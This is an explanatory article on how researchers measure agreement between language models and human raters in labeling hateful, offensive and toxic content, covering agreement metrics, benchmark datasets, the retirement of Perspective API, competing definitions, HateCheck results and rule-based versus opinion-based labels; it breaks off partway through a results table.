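# Do language models judge hateful and offensive content as people do? Agreement tests and the limits of yes-or-no labels

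## How a model's verdicts are compared with people's

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages may stay on a website. Much of it depends on judging tone and intent, such as whether a remark is hateful, whether a joke goes too far, or whether a comment is rude enough to drive others out of the discussion. People do some of this work, and software does a great deal of it. For years that software was mostly small classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories), but increasingly it is large language models, the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take instructions in ordinary words. Social scientists use the same tools to count abuse across millions of posts, and AI companies use them to check what their own models write.

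Researchers measure how well a model judges whether comments are hateful by asking people to judge the same comments and counting how often the model gives the same answer. They use people's judgments because no objective test can settle the question.

### From votes to a gold label

The procedure varies little from study to study. Researchers collect texts, usually from social media, and pay several raters (many papers call them annotators) to answer the same question about each one. They then combine the answers, usually by majority vote, into a single gold label, which they treat as correct even though it doesn't show how divided the raters were. They ask a model the same question and compute a score by comparing its answers with the gold labels.

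Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, followed all of these steps in one study. They took posts in English and Spanish from existing datasets, kept only those with exactly three raters, and used the majority vote as the gold label. They then told each of three small open models that it was a content moderation system and should answer True if the message contained hate speech and False if it did not, with nothing added. This short instruction contained no definition of hate speech and no examples. They also blocked every output except those two words, so each model gave exactly one verdict per post to compare with the raters' majority.

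Seemingly minor choices about labels can change such a test. HateXplain, one of the datasets, labels posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. To get a yes-or-no label, Piot and colleagues counted offensive posts as not hateful, which makes about 29% of the posts positive. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, instead grouped hate speech and offensive posts together as "toxic" when testing classifiers for bias. With the same posts and votes, this makes about 59% of the posts with a majority label positive.

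### What the scores measure

Suppose 1,000 comments have gone through this procedure and a majority of raters called 76 of them toxic. A model reads the same comments and flags 220, including 60 of the 76. It has caught 60 toxic comments, missed 16, wrongly flagged 160 and correctly passed 764.

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the model and the gold label agree, here 824 of 1,000, or 82.4%. A labeler (a model or classifier doing the raters' job) that never flags anything would score higher, at 92.4%, because it agrees with the raters on all 924 acceptable comments. When toxic comments are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how a labeler treats the acceptable ones.

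Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 60 of 220, or 27%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model found, here 60 of 76, or 79%. Either one is easy to raise alone. A model that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most blatant comment will probably have perfect precision. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, drops when either is low, and is 0.41 here. F1 leaves out the 764 comments that the model correctly left unflagged, so it would be the same if there were ten times as many of them.

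Cohen's kappa asks how much of the agreement is more than luck. If raters and model both say "not toxic" most of the time, they will agree on most comments even if neither has read a word. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the usual formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the raters' share of "toxic" answers times the model's share, plus the same product for "not toxic" answers. The raters answered "toxic" 7.6% of the time and the model 22%; they answered "not toxic" 92.4% and 78% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 0.076 × 0.22 + 0.924 × 0.78, or about 0.737. The observed agreement is 0.824, so kappa is (0.824 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737), or about 0.33, which is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Piot and colleagues note that researchers often read values from 0.2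 to 0.4 as fair or moderate. For the model that never flags, expected and observed agreement are both 0.924, so kappa is 0.

| Labeler | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags 220 comments, 60 of them toxic | 82.4% | 27% | 79% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Never flags | 92.4% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 7.6% | 7.6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0 |

The correction depends on the definition of luck. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, lists several. The simplest assumes that each party answers by tossing a fair coin, so expected agreement is always 0.5. Under that definition, the model in the example would score 0.65 and the one that never flags would score 0.85, so the useless labeler would again rank higher. Cohen's version avoids this because it accounts for how often each party gives each answer.

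Kappa can change with the base rate, the share of texts with a positive gold label, even when the model is no better or worse. If the same model, which catches 79% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 17% of the others, judged 1,000 comments of which 500 were toxic, its accuracy would barely move, to 81%, but F1 would double to 0.80 and kappa would rise to 0.62. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the raters in the original example had called 220 comments toxic and the model had flagged only 76, with the same 60 in common, accuracy, F1 and kappa would all be unchanged. To learn whether a model flags too much or too little, a reader needs precision and recall, or the false-positive rate, which is 160 of 924 in the original example.

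Krippendorff's alpha is another common measure. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of raters, missing ratings and graded answers, so dataset builders use it to report how much their raters agreed. Because it is a single figure for the whole dataset, it does not show which texts or raters caused the disagreement.

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the texts, from least to most offensive, agree. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), with 0 meaning no correlation. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, used it to compare models' answers with soft labels, the share of raters who called each text offensive. They asked each model about every text at five randomness settings, averaged its answers into a score between 0 and 1, and checked whether texts that more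 raters called offensive also got higher scores. A model can do well on this test while scoring every text too high, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order.

### Four datasets that recur

Most of the evidence on how language models judge content comes from a few collections of labeled texts, which researchers reuse because gathering new votes is slow and expensive. Four of these collections appear repeatedly.

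| Dataset | Texts | Source | What the raters answered | Raters per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments | 1,804,875 comments | Online comment forums | How toxic is it? (four answers) | Up to ten, more for some |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | Twitter and Gab | Hate speech, offensive or normal? | Three |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 comments | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | Ten questions, from sentiment to genocide | About four for most |
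| MD-Agreement | 10,753 tweets | Twitter, 2020 | Offensive or not? | Five |

Civil Comments was a commenting platform that closed in 2017 and made its archive public. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, published toxicity labels for the comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Some comments went to more than 100 raters, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Each comment has a score between 0 and 1, and researchers who need a binary label commonly use 0.5 as the cutoff, as *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) did. About 8% of the comments are toxic, close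 to the rate in the worked example.

For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues searched Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network, for words common in abusive posts, so the collection contains far more abuse than an ordinary feed. Of its 5,935 hateful posts, 5,227 came from Gab. The researchers ran a trial round with 621 candidate raters and kept 253. Even so, the raters' alpha was only 0.46. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives 0.42. On 919 posts, the three raters gave three different answers, and the researchers left those posts out of their analysis.

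Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) introduced the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They recruited 11,143 raters in the United States and gave each 26 comments. They asked ten questions about each comment, including whether it was disrespectful, dehumanized its target or called for violence, and a statistical model combines the answers into one continuous score. A reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 ratings according to *Rating the Raters* (2026), links the raters' work. Studies that need a yes-or-no label use only the question about hate speech overall, and often only part of the corpus. Piot and colleagues, for example, kept only comments with exactly three raters and no "unclear" answers, which left 9,133 comments.

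Unlike the other datasets, MD-Agreement was deliberately built to include tweets that people disagree about. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, and ran five slightly different classifiers on 400,000 of them. They then gave raters equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers were unanimous, split four to one and split three to two. To avoid mistaking careless work for disagreement, they included a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five and excluded raters who got fewer than 70% of those right. The five raters were unanimous on 42% of the tweets and split three to two on 28%. They estimate that the figures for the full pool of 400,000 would have been about 69% and 12%. MD-Agreement therefore tests models on much harder texts than a random sample of Twitter would.

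In MD-Agreement, 31% of the tweets are offensive by the raters' majority vote, while 8% of the comments in Civil Comments are toxic. F1 and kappa both depend on this base rate, so the kappas of two models tested on different datasets are weak evidence of which model did better.

### The end of Perspective

For most of a decade, Perspective API did much of this labeling. Jigsaw built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched it in 2017. Other programs send it a short text, and it returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It is free and fast and covers 18 languages. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances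 in AI and shrinking demand for a stand-alone tool.

Language models are the obvious replacement for Perspective. On the support forum of Discourse, a widely used program for running online forums, people who had relied on its Perspective plugin asked what to do next and were told to switch to language models. It is less clear that these models are ready. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models handle slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, found low agreement with raters for both general-purpose models and systems made for moderation. How well models agree with people was long a concern for specialists, but many websites and research groups now have to choose a replacement within weeks.

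Researchers have used Perspective, the older tool, as a measuring instrument more often than they have tested it, which is a warning about the newer tools. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers ran it on a labeled dataset and reported how well it matched the labels. In another 140, they used it as a measuring instrument. Social scientists used it to track the tone of online debate (50 papers), AI developers to remove toxic text from training data (29), and evaluators to grade or probe language models (61). The remaining 18 were critiques.

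Even the 83 tests are weaker evidence than they seem. When a dataset's raters had judged hate speech or offensiveness, the test measured how closely a toxicity score tracks a different property. Raters who had judged toxicity had usually followed the same rating scheme that produced Perspective's training data. For Civil Comments, for example, Borkan and colleagues gave raters the guidelines that Jigsaw had published for Perspective, then used the labels to compare two versions of Perspective. High agreement in such a test shows that the program has learned the scheme, but it is no evidence that the scheme captures toxicity.

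Papers that used Perspective as a measuring tool were affected by its faults, many of which Hartmann and colleagues list. Some papers used the toxicity score as a stand-in for a different concept. On tweets by members of the US Congress, for example, no cut-off on the score gets an F1 above 0.33 against human coding of political incivility. Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without assigning version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark, even though the models themselves had not changed.

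Outside critics found other faults in Perspective. In one comparison, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also over-flagged African-American English and posts by LGBT users. Jigsaw never documented who its raters were or how they had worked, so critics could not tell whether the raters, their instructions or the texts caused these faults.

The most serious criticism is that Perspective has been used in a circular way. Developers used it to filter language models' training text, researchers used its scores as training labels for other systems, and evaluators then graded the results with it. If Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, and a model that has learned to avoid the dialect gets a good safety score. The evaluation doesn't reveal the error because it uses the same tool. This practice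 continued into the service's last year. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, generated text with an older language model and with DExperts, a method for steering models away from toxic output, and graded all of it with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods whose training labels came from Perspective.

The extent of the damage the loop did is unknown. *Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for the loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, not on a measurement of its size. They also point out that Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its closed competitors did about theirs, so the long list of known faults does not show that Perspective is worse than the others. The rescoring result has stronger support because the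 label changes could be observed directly.

Before Perspective's shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including Civil Comments, HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech. They want researchers to use the archive only for comparison with past work, and to rely on human labels for new tests where they can. None of the replacements they looked at satisfies them. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, as Jigsaw could with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models made for moderation whose weights anyone can download, accept a written policy along with the text, so whoever writes the prompt, rather than a single company,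 chooses the definition of toxicity.

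## Hateful, offensive, toxic and harmful: what each word asks

Anyone who replaces Perspective with a language model has to tell the model what to look for. Words such as hateful, offensive, toxic, abusive and harmful mean different things, though researchers and companies often use them interchangeably. "You make me sick" is rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion, so it is probably toxic, but it attacks nobody's race or religion, so by most definitions it isn't hateful. If raters were asked whether this comment is toxic and a model was asked whether it is hateful, their answers would differ even if both had understood the comment.

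### Separating hate from offense

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) showed that offensive words are a poor sign of hate speech, though many early studies had treated them as one. The researchers collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a site that compiles words internet users regard as hate speech. At least three raters labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them to consider context and not to treat any single word as proof of hate speech. By majority vote, only 5% of the tweets were hate speech, while 76% were offensive but not hate speech.

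The raters tended to call racist and homophobic slurs hateful but sexist ones only offensive, although the definition they were given covers any targeted group. They also made plain mistakes, such as labeling a tweet as hate speech when it objected to the name of the Washington Redskins football team. Davidson and colleagues suspect that raters skimmed the tweet and reacted to the word "Redskins".

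In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared the definitions behind six English datasets to see whether the same word had the same meaning in each, and found direct conflicts. For example, Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset counts a tweet as hate speech if it uses a racial or sexist slur, a rule that Davidson and colleagues told their raters not to follow.

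Fortuna and colleagues then checked whether the texts differed too. They represented the words in each message as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each category, and measured the distances between the averages. Davidson's hate speech was close to the "identity hate" category in a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for Jigsaw, but farther from Waseem and Hovy's hate speech. Toxicity in one dataset and aggression in another were not close, though both were meant as catch-all terms. These distances also reflect topic and website, so they are weaker evidence than the conflicting rules. The Wikipedia labels were also inconsistent with each other. Insults and identity hate were supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but 301 comments had the insult label without the toxic one, and 54 had the identity-hate label without it. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most of the public datasets are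 incompatible, and urged researchers to define their categories precisely and arrange them in a hierarchy.

### Five definitions

Hateful content attacks people because of their group identity. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as "abuse that is targeted at a protected group", or at someone for belonging to one. The protected characteristics include age, disability, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation.

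Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements and found four at the core: some form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic that the target's group shares. The first three alone describe offensive language. Hate speech is therefore one kind of offensive language, and much offensive language falls outside it. Melis and colleagues advise against making "protected group" part of the core, because the phrase needs its own definition, which varies with law and culture.

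Offensive content is content that offends, whether or not it targets a group. This definition leaves out who is offended. Fortuna and colleagues raise this objection to Davidson's category, asking "Offensive for whom?" Two raters can give opposite answers about the same joke and both be right about whether it offends them. Melis and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the content shows "malevolent intentions", but raters then have to guess the writer's motives.

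Perspective defines toxic content as disrespectful enough to be "likely to make people leave a discussion", and the raters of Civil Comments used the same definition. Raters therefore have to predict how other people will behave. The Wikipedia guidelines, as *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) summarizes them, count rude and aggressive comments as toxic along with hateful ones, so toxicity is much broader than hate. Perspective also had a separate score for "identity attack", which is far closer to hate speech and was a better option for researchers who used the toxicity score to find it.

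"Abusive" has the least settled meaning of the five words. *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (2020) uses it for everything from "simple profanities" to threats and severe insults. Other researchers label hate speech separately and use "abusive" only for what remains. In a widely used Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues, raters chose among abusive, hateful, spam and normal, and the abusive tweets outnumber the hateful ones by 27,150 to 4,965. Some definitions instead depend on whether the author intended harm. *Beyond Traditional Classifiers* (Barakat and Jaf, 2025) dropped texts labeled "abusive" from its tests of language models because they may or may not be hateful. This makes the labels cleaner but also removes many of the texts on which a model could confuse abusive with hateful content.

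Harmful content is content with bad consequences, such as violence, discrimination or damage to someone's health. Davidson and colleagues say there is a consensus that hate speech is at least "potentially harmful" to disadvantaged groups. In the taxonomy by Melis and colleagues, however, consequences are an optional element that only some definitions mention. A rater who sees a single post can't observe its consequences, so labeling it "harmful" is a prediction. Whether a post is harmful may be the right question for a company deciding what to remove, but it is harder to answer from the text alone than whether the post is hateful, offensive or toxic.

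### Five hard cases

Applying these definitions to difficult texts shows how far apart they are.

| Text | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Abusive | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A slur reclaimed by the group it targets | No, by most definitions | Depends on the audience | Depends on the forum | Only if any profanity counts | Unlikely |
| A slur quoted to condemn it | No | To some readers | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
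| Profanity between friends | No | Not to the friends | Not to the friends | Only if any profanity counts | Unlikely |
| A polite argument that a group is inferior | Yes | Yes, to many | Unclear | Unclear | Plausibly |
| An insult aimed at one individual | No, unless it is for a group identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, to that person |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, with pride or affection. The wording can be identical to abuse, so whether it is hateful depends on who is speaking, which the text alone often doesn't reveal. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, and uses that prediction when classifying the slur. On Italian and Spanish tweets, it did about as well as a standard classifier. Even when the speaker is known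 and the slur isn't hateful, it may still be offensive, since an older member of the same group may find it painful.

When a comment quotes a slur to condemn it, "hateful" is easier to rule out, because the author is attacking the attitude that the slur expresses. A newspaper that asks readers not to use offensive words may still want the comment edited, but that doesn't make its author hateful.

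How people judge profanity between friends depends mostly on the audience. "You absolute bastard" can be a greeting, and neither friend will leave the conversation over it, but a stranger who reads the exchange on a public page may feel differently. The broadest definition of abusive covers the exchange whoever reads it, because that definition includes any swearing.

A politely worded argument that a certain people are less intelligent contains no swearing, so a filter that looks for rudeness could easily miss it. It is still hateful under the several definitions that name claims of inferiority. Whether it is toxic depends on whether raters take "disrespectful" to describe the tone or the claim. Fortuna and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice, because Perspective recognized open aggression better than covert aggression, which is often expressed in insincerely polite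 phrases.

The label for an insult can depend on whether it targets one person or a group. *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) gives examples of a sexist insult that counts as abusive when it is about one woman and as hate when it is about all women. Waseem and Hovy's rule would make both hate speech, because both use a sexist slur. OpenAI's moderation service has separate categories for the two situations. *Policy Over Purpose* quotes its definitions, in which "hate" is based on characteristics such as race or religion, while "harassment" can be directed at "any target".

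### Testing the hard cases

HateCheck was the first large attempt to test such distinctions one at a time. Röttger and colleagues asked 21 people at 16 organizations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong, then used the answers and earlier research to design 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, such as threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other 11 contain text that resembles hate but is not hateful, including reclaimed slurs, quoted hate and abuse of individuals. The researchers wrote most of the 3,728 short texts from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with each of seven groups, so that they could compare how a model treats each group.

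In December 2020, Perspective's identity-attack score correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It got 28% of the reclaimed slurs right, 16% of the denunciations that quoted hate, and 4% of negated statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Two versions of BERT, a smaller language model that the researchers had trained on labeled tweets, made similar mistakes. All three systems correctly classified at least 98% of the texts with ordinary swearing. They had apparently learned to treat certain slurs and phrases as signs of hate, and made little use of the words around them.

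Newer models do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on hateful and harmless texts, was between 95% and 97%, while Perspective's in 2020 works out at 69%. Quoted hate is no longer a general problem, though MiniMax still flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate to denounce it. Its explanations described the words as quotations but still classed them as hateful.

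Some of the progress may come from models having been trained on the test. HateCheck has been public for years, and Melis and colleagues suspected that the training data for Llama 3, a model from 2024, included it, because the model scored best with no definition. Yet Llama 3 misjudged 94% of the texts written to oppose hate, so any training on the test did not fix this weakness.

All four of the newer models were still wrong on the same 26 texts. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about three. Of the 26 texts, 24 targeted an individual or a group without protected status, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts these as not hateful, but the models called them hateful. The models seem to use "hateful" to mean something closer to "abusive". Melis and colleagues saw a hint of this in Mistral, another older model, which scored the same on HateCheck whether they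 gave it no definition or a definition of merely offensive language. This might not matter to a company that wants to remove personal abuse as well as hate speech, but a researcher counting hate speech would get too high a number.

Models make the opposite mistake with women by missing hate speech against them. On sentences that differed only in the group named, Hy4 missed hatred of women 8.3 percentage points more often than hatred of the other six groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 called "I really can't stand trans people like you" hate speech, but judged the same sentence about women to be personal dislike of one individual. An older BERT model, which Röttger and colleagues trained on Davidson's tweets, was right on only 35% of the texts about women and on about 70% of those about each of the other groups. Davidson's raters had treated sexist words as merely offensive, which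 probably explains much of that gap. There is no such direct explanation for the newer models.

Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to the instructions, but this did not solve the problem. The gaps for women shrank by less than two points, which could be chance, even though the definition lists sex. The added definition also unintentionally narrowed what Hy4 judged hateful. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list.

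Reclaimed slurs also remain difficult for models, at least outside HateCheck's own examples. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight systems, mostly from 2024, on 300 real and constructed posts containing one of three slurs. Raters from the targeted communities judged each post assuming its author belonged to their community. Cohen's kappa between the systems and the raters' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and was negative for almost every system on the slur reclaimed by Black Americans. WildGuard, a model made for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and made others worse. These results may not hold for the latest models, but GLM-5.3-Flash also flagged reclaimed slurs in the 2026 test, where they made up eight of the 13 harmless texts about Black people that it flagged.

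A high HateCheck score shows that a model can handle cases that are hard for software but easy for people who know the definition. Röttger and colleagues left out anything on which their interviewees or the literature lacked broad agreement, including humor. They then trained ten raters, had five check each text, and removed the few texts with unclear labels. The raters' agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, far closer than HateXplain's raters reached on real posts. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness. HateCheck itself covers only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten other languages but dropped reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the method to Southeast Asian languages.

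### Tone and content as separate labels

The polite argument for a group's inferiority and the friendly profanity differ both in how they are phrased and in what they claim. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the single question with two, one about incivility and one about intolerance. Incivility is a "rude, disrespectful or dismissive" tone. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes used to disqualify a group. The researchers applied both labels to 2,030 captioned images from Hateful Memes, a collection whose creators had labelled each image only as hateful or not. Those creators had considered a separate offensive category but rejected it because they found the boundary "murky".

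Half of the memes were civil and tolerant, and 31% were both uncivil and intolerant. Another 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were intolerant but civil in tone. The two properties can therefore occur separately, but about five in six intolerant memes were also uncivil. The labels also take some expertise to apply. Two specialists agreed well, with kappas of 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but their agreement with a trained non-specialist was only between 0.37 and 0.42.

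Herrmann and colleagues then tested which of the new labels best matched the original one. Treating every intolerant meme as hateful reproduced the original label in 89% of cases, compared with 80% for treating every uncivil meme as hateful and 88% for requiring both. The 89% and 88% are too close to show whether "hateful" meant intolerant or both intolerant and uncivil. The label varied more clearly with the kind of intolerance. More than 90% of the racist, sexist, ableist and religiously intolerant memes were labelled hateful. Among the 63 memes that expressed political intolerance, for example by calling for the elimination of political opponents, only 35% were, the same share as in the whole sample. The original definition lists characteristics such as race, religion and disability but not political views, so a model that labels such a meme not hateful agrees with the benchmark, whether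 or not the meme is harmful.

To see whether the extra labels help models, Herrmann and colleagues trained two small open models that read images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. They also tested GPT-5.1 without training it. These are the shares of test memes that Qwen and GPT-5.1 judged correctly:

| Model and training | Hateful | Uncivil | Intolerant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
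| GPT-5.1, no extra training | 80% | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 68% | 56% | 58% |
| Qwen, hateful label only | 77% | 70% | 78% |
| Qwen, uncivil and intolerant labels | 75% | 77% | 76% |
| Qwen, all three labels | 82% | 82% | 81% |

When trained only on the hateful label, Qwen recognized intolerance as well as it did when trained on the intolerance label, but it recognized incivility poorly. This fits the finding that the hateful label mostly tracks content. Training on all three labels gave the best scores, and it also raised LLaVA's scores by one to three points over training on each task's own labels.

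That advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The test set has only 407 memes, and when Herrmann and colleagues repeated the training five times and averaged the results on separate validation data, much of the gain disappeared. LLaVA still improved at spotting hateful memes, from 64% to 73%. Qwen improved only from 65% to 68% on that task, and it scored lower on intolerance with all three labels (69%) than with just the two finer ones (76%). In some of Qwen's runs, many of its answers contained no usable label.

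The finer labels also changed the kind of mistake the models made. After training on the hateful label, LLaVA missed 75% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. After training on the finer labels, it missed 52% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the tolerant ones. For Qwen, the miss rate fell from 58% to 36% and the false-positive rate rose from 4% to 9%. Herrmann and colleagues present this as a better balance, and for moderators worried about missing abuse it probably is. But the first set of figures measures errors in detecting hate and the second measures errors in detecting intolerance, so part of the change may come from the new question rather than better training.

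## Personal opinion or written rule: what a label records

Even when raters share a definition of "hateful", they can be asked for their opinion ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?") or asked to apply a written rule, whatever they think of it ("Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"). Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) called the first approach descriptive labeling and the second prescriptive labeling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

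In descriptive labeling, disagreement is part of the result. If 12 of 20 raters find a joke hateful, the labels record that split. In prescriptive labeling, disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the rule or that the rule doesn't settle the case. Röttger and colleagues don't think either method is better. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who studies attitudes, and prescriptive labels suit a company that has a policy to enforce. They criticize most dataset creators for never choosing between the methods, which leaves their labels an unknown mixture of the two.

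They tested how much the choice matters by giving 200 of Davidson's tweets to 60 raters, divided at random into three groups of 20.

| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

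Detailed guidelines brought raters close to agreement, but a short definition made no difference. Raters who had only the definition disagreed about much the same posts as raters asked for their opinions, so they were probably giving opinions too. A dataset built on a one-sentence definition may therefore record its raters' opinions, even if its creators present the definition as a rule.

### One comment, two correct labels

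Most people asked whether they personally find the comment "I despise women" hateful would probably say yes. Bulgaria's legal definition of hate speech covers race, religion, nationality and ethnicity but omits gender and sexual orientation, according to Bunovska (2026), in *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). A rater applying that definition would have to say no. Both labels are correct, because the first records a personal opinion and the second records whether the comment meets a written definition.

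A label is correct only for the question the rater answered, and opinion and rule give opposite answers on some texts. Because a model gives one verdict per text, it must then contradict one of them. For example, a model that reacts to "I despise women" as most people do will match the opinion labels but misapply Bulgarian law. If it applies the law exactly, it will seem to miss hatred of women when researchers compare its verdicts with opinions. An agreement score, high or low, doesn't show whether a model can follow a policy unless the reader knows which kind of label the test used.

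Bunovska's results show that the effect can be large even between two written rules. She labeled the same test sentences separately under each definition. Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, judged the sentences without being given a definition. The same verdicts got an F1 of 0.86 against the labels for Croatian law but only 0.52 against those for Bulgarian law. Some of the drop occurred because fewer sentences are hateful under the Bulgarian definition, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 43% to 66%.

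### Rules need interpreting too

A fair objection is that applying a rule also takes judgment, so prescriptive labels are partly opinion too. Röttger and colleagues concede much of this, noting that no guidelines cover every case and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They also cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it.

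Short, broad rules are the hardest to apply. On the website *Would it stay up?*, Simon Karg uses CoPE, a model made for reading policies, to check test statements against 29 versions of nine platforms' written rules. One of Snapchat's rules prohibits posts that demean or defame people, or encourage discrimination against them, because of traits such as their religion or immigration status. CoPE labeled a statement criticizing immigration policy as a violation of this rule, with up to 79% confidence. Karg wrote the statement as an example of acceptable speech and counts the label as an error, but he also blames the rule, which does little to separate criticism of a policy from an attack on people.

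A written rule makes disagreements easier to resolve. When two people have opposite opinions of a joke, there may be nothing to correct, but if they disagree while applying a rule, each can point to the clause they relied on, and whoever wrote the rule can clarify it. Outsiders can also read the rule and challenge it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each text, a link missing from almost all earlier datasets. A reviewer can then tell whether a problem came from a careless rater or an unclear rule.

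This reply works well for rules as detailed as the guidelines in Röttger's experiment. It is much weaker for a one-line rule, since raters given only a short definition agreed no more than raters giving their own opinions. A kappa of 0.78 shows only that raters read the guidelines in the same way, and they could all have misread them.

### Putting the rule in the prompt

The obvious way to get prescriptive labels from a language model is to paste the rule into the prompt. Five bachelor's theses from one TU Delft research project, published in June 2026, examined the effect. They mostly tested small and fairly old open models, and four relied on HateCheck or an extended version of it, whose short template sentences are far tidier than real posts. But some used actual laws and platform policies, which few earlier tests had done.

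Bunovska compared two laws, two platform policies and two definitions built from the Hate Speech Criteria, an academic framework that divides a definition into components such as the target group and what the text incites. Because she relabeled the sentences for each definition, her scores measure whether a model followed the rule it was given. The table shows how much each definition changed the results compared with a prompt with no definition. FPR is the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

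| Definition in the prompt | F1, Flan-T5 | F1, Qwen2.5-3B | FPR, Flan-T5 | FPR, Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulgarian law | +0.04 | +0.02 | −12 | −5 |
| Croatian law | +0.02 | +0.01 | −14 | −10 |
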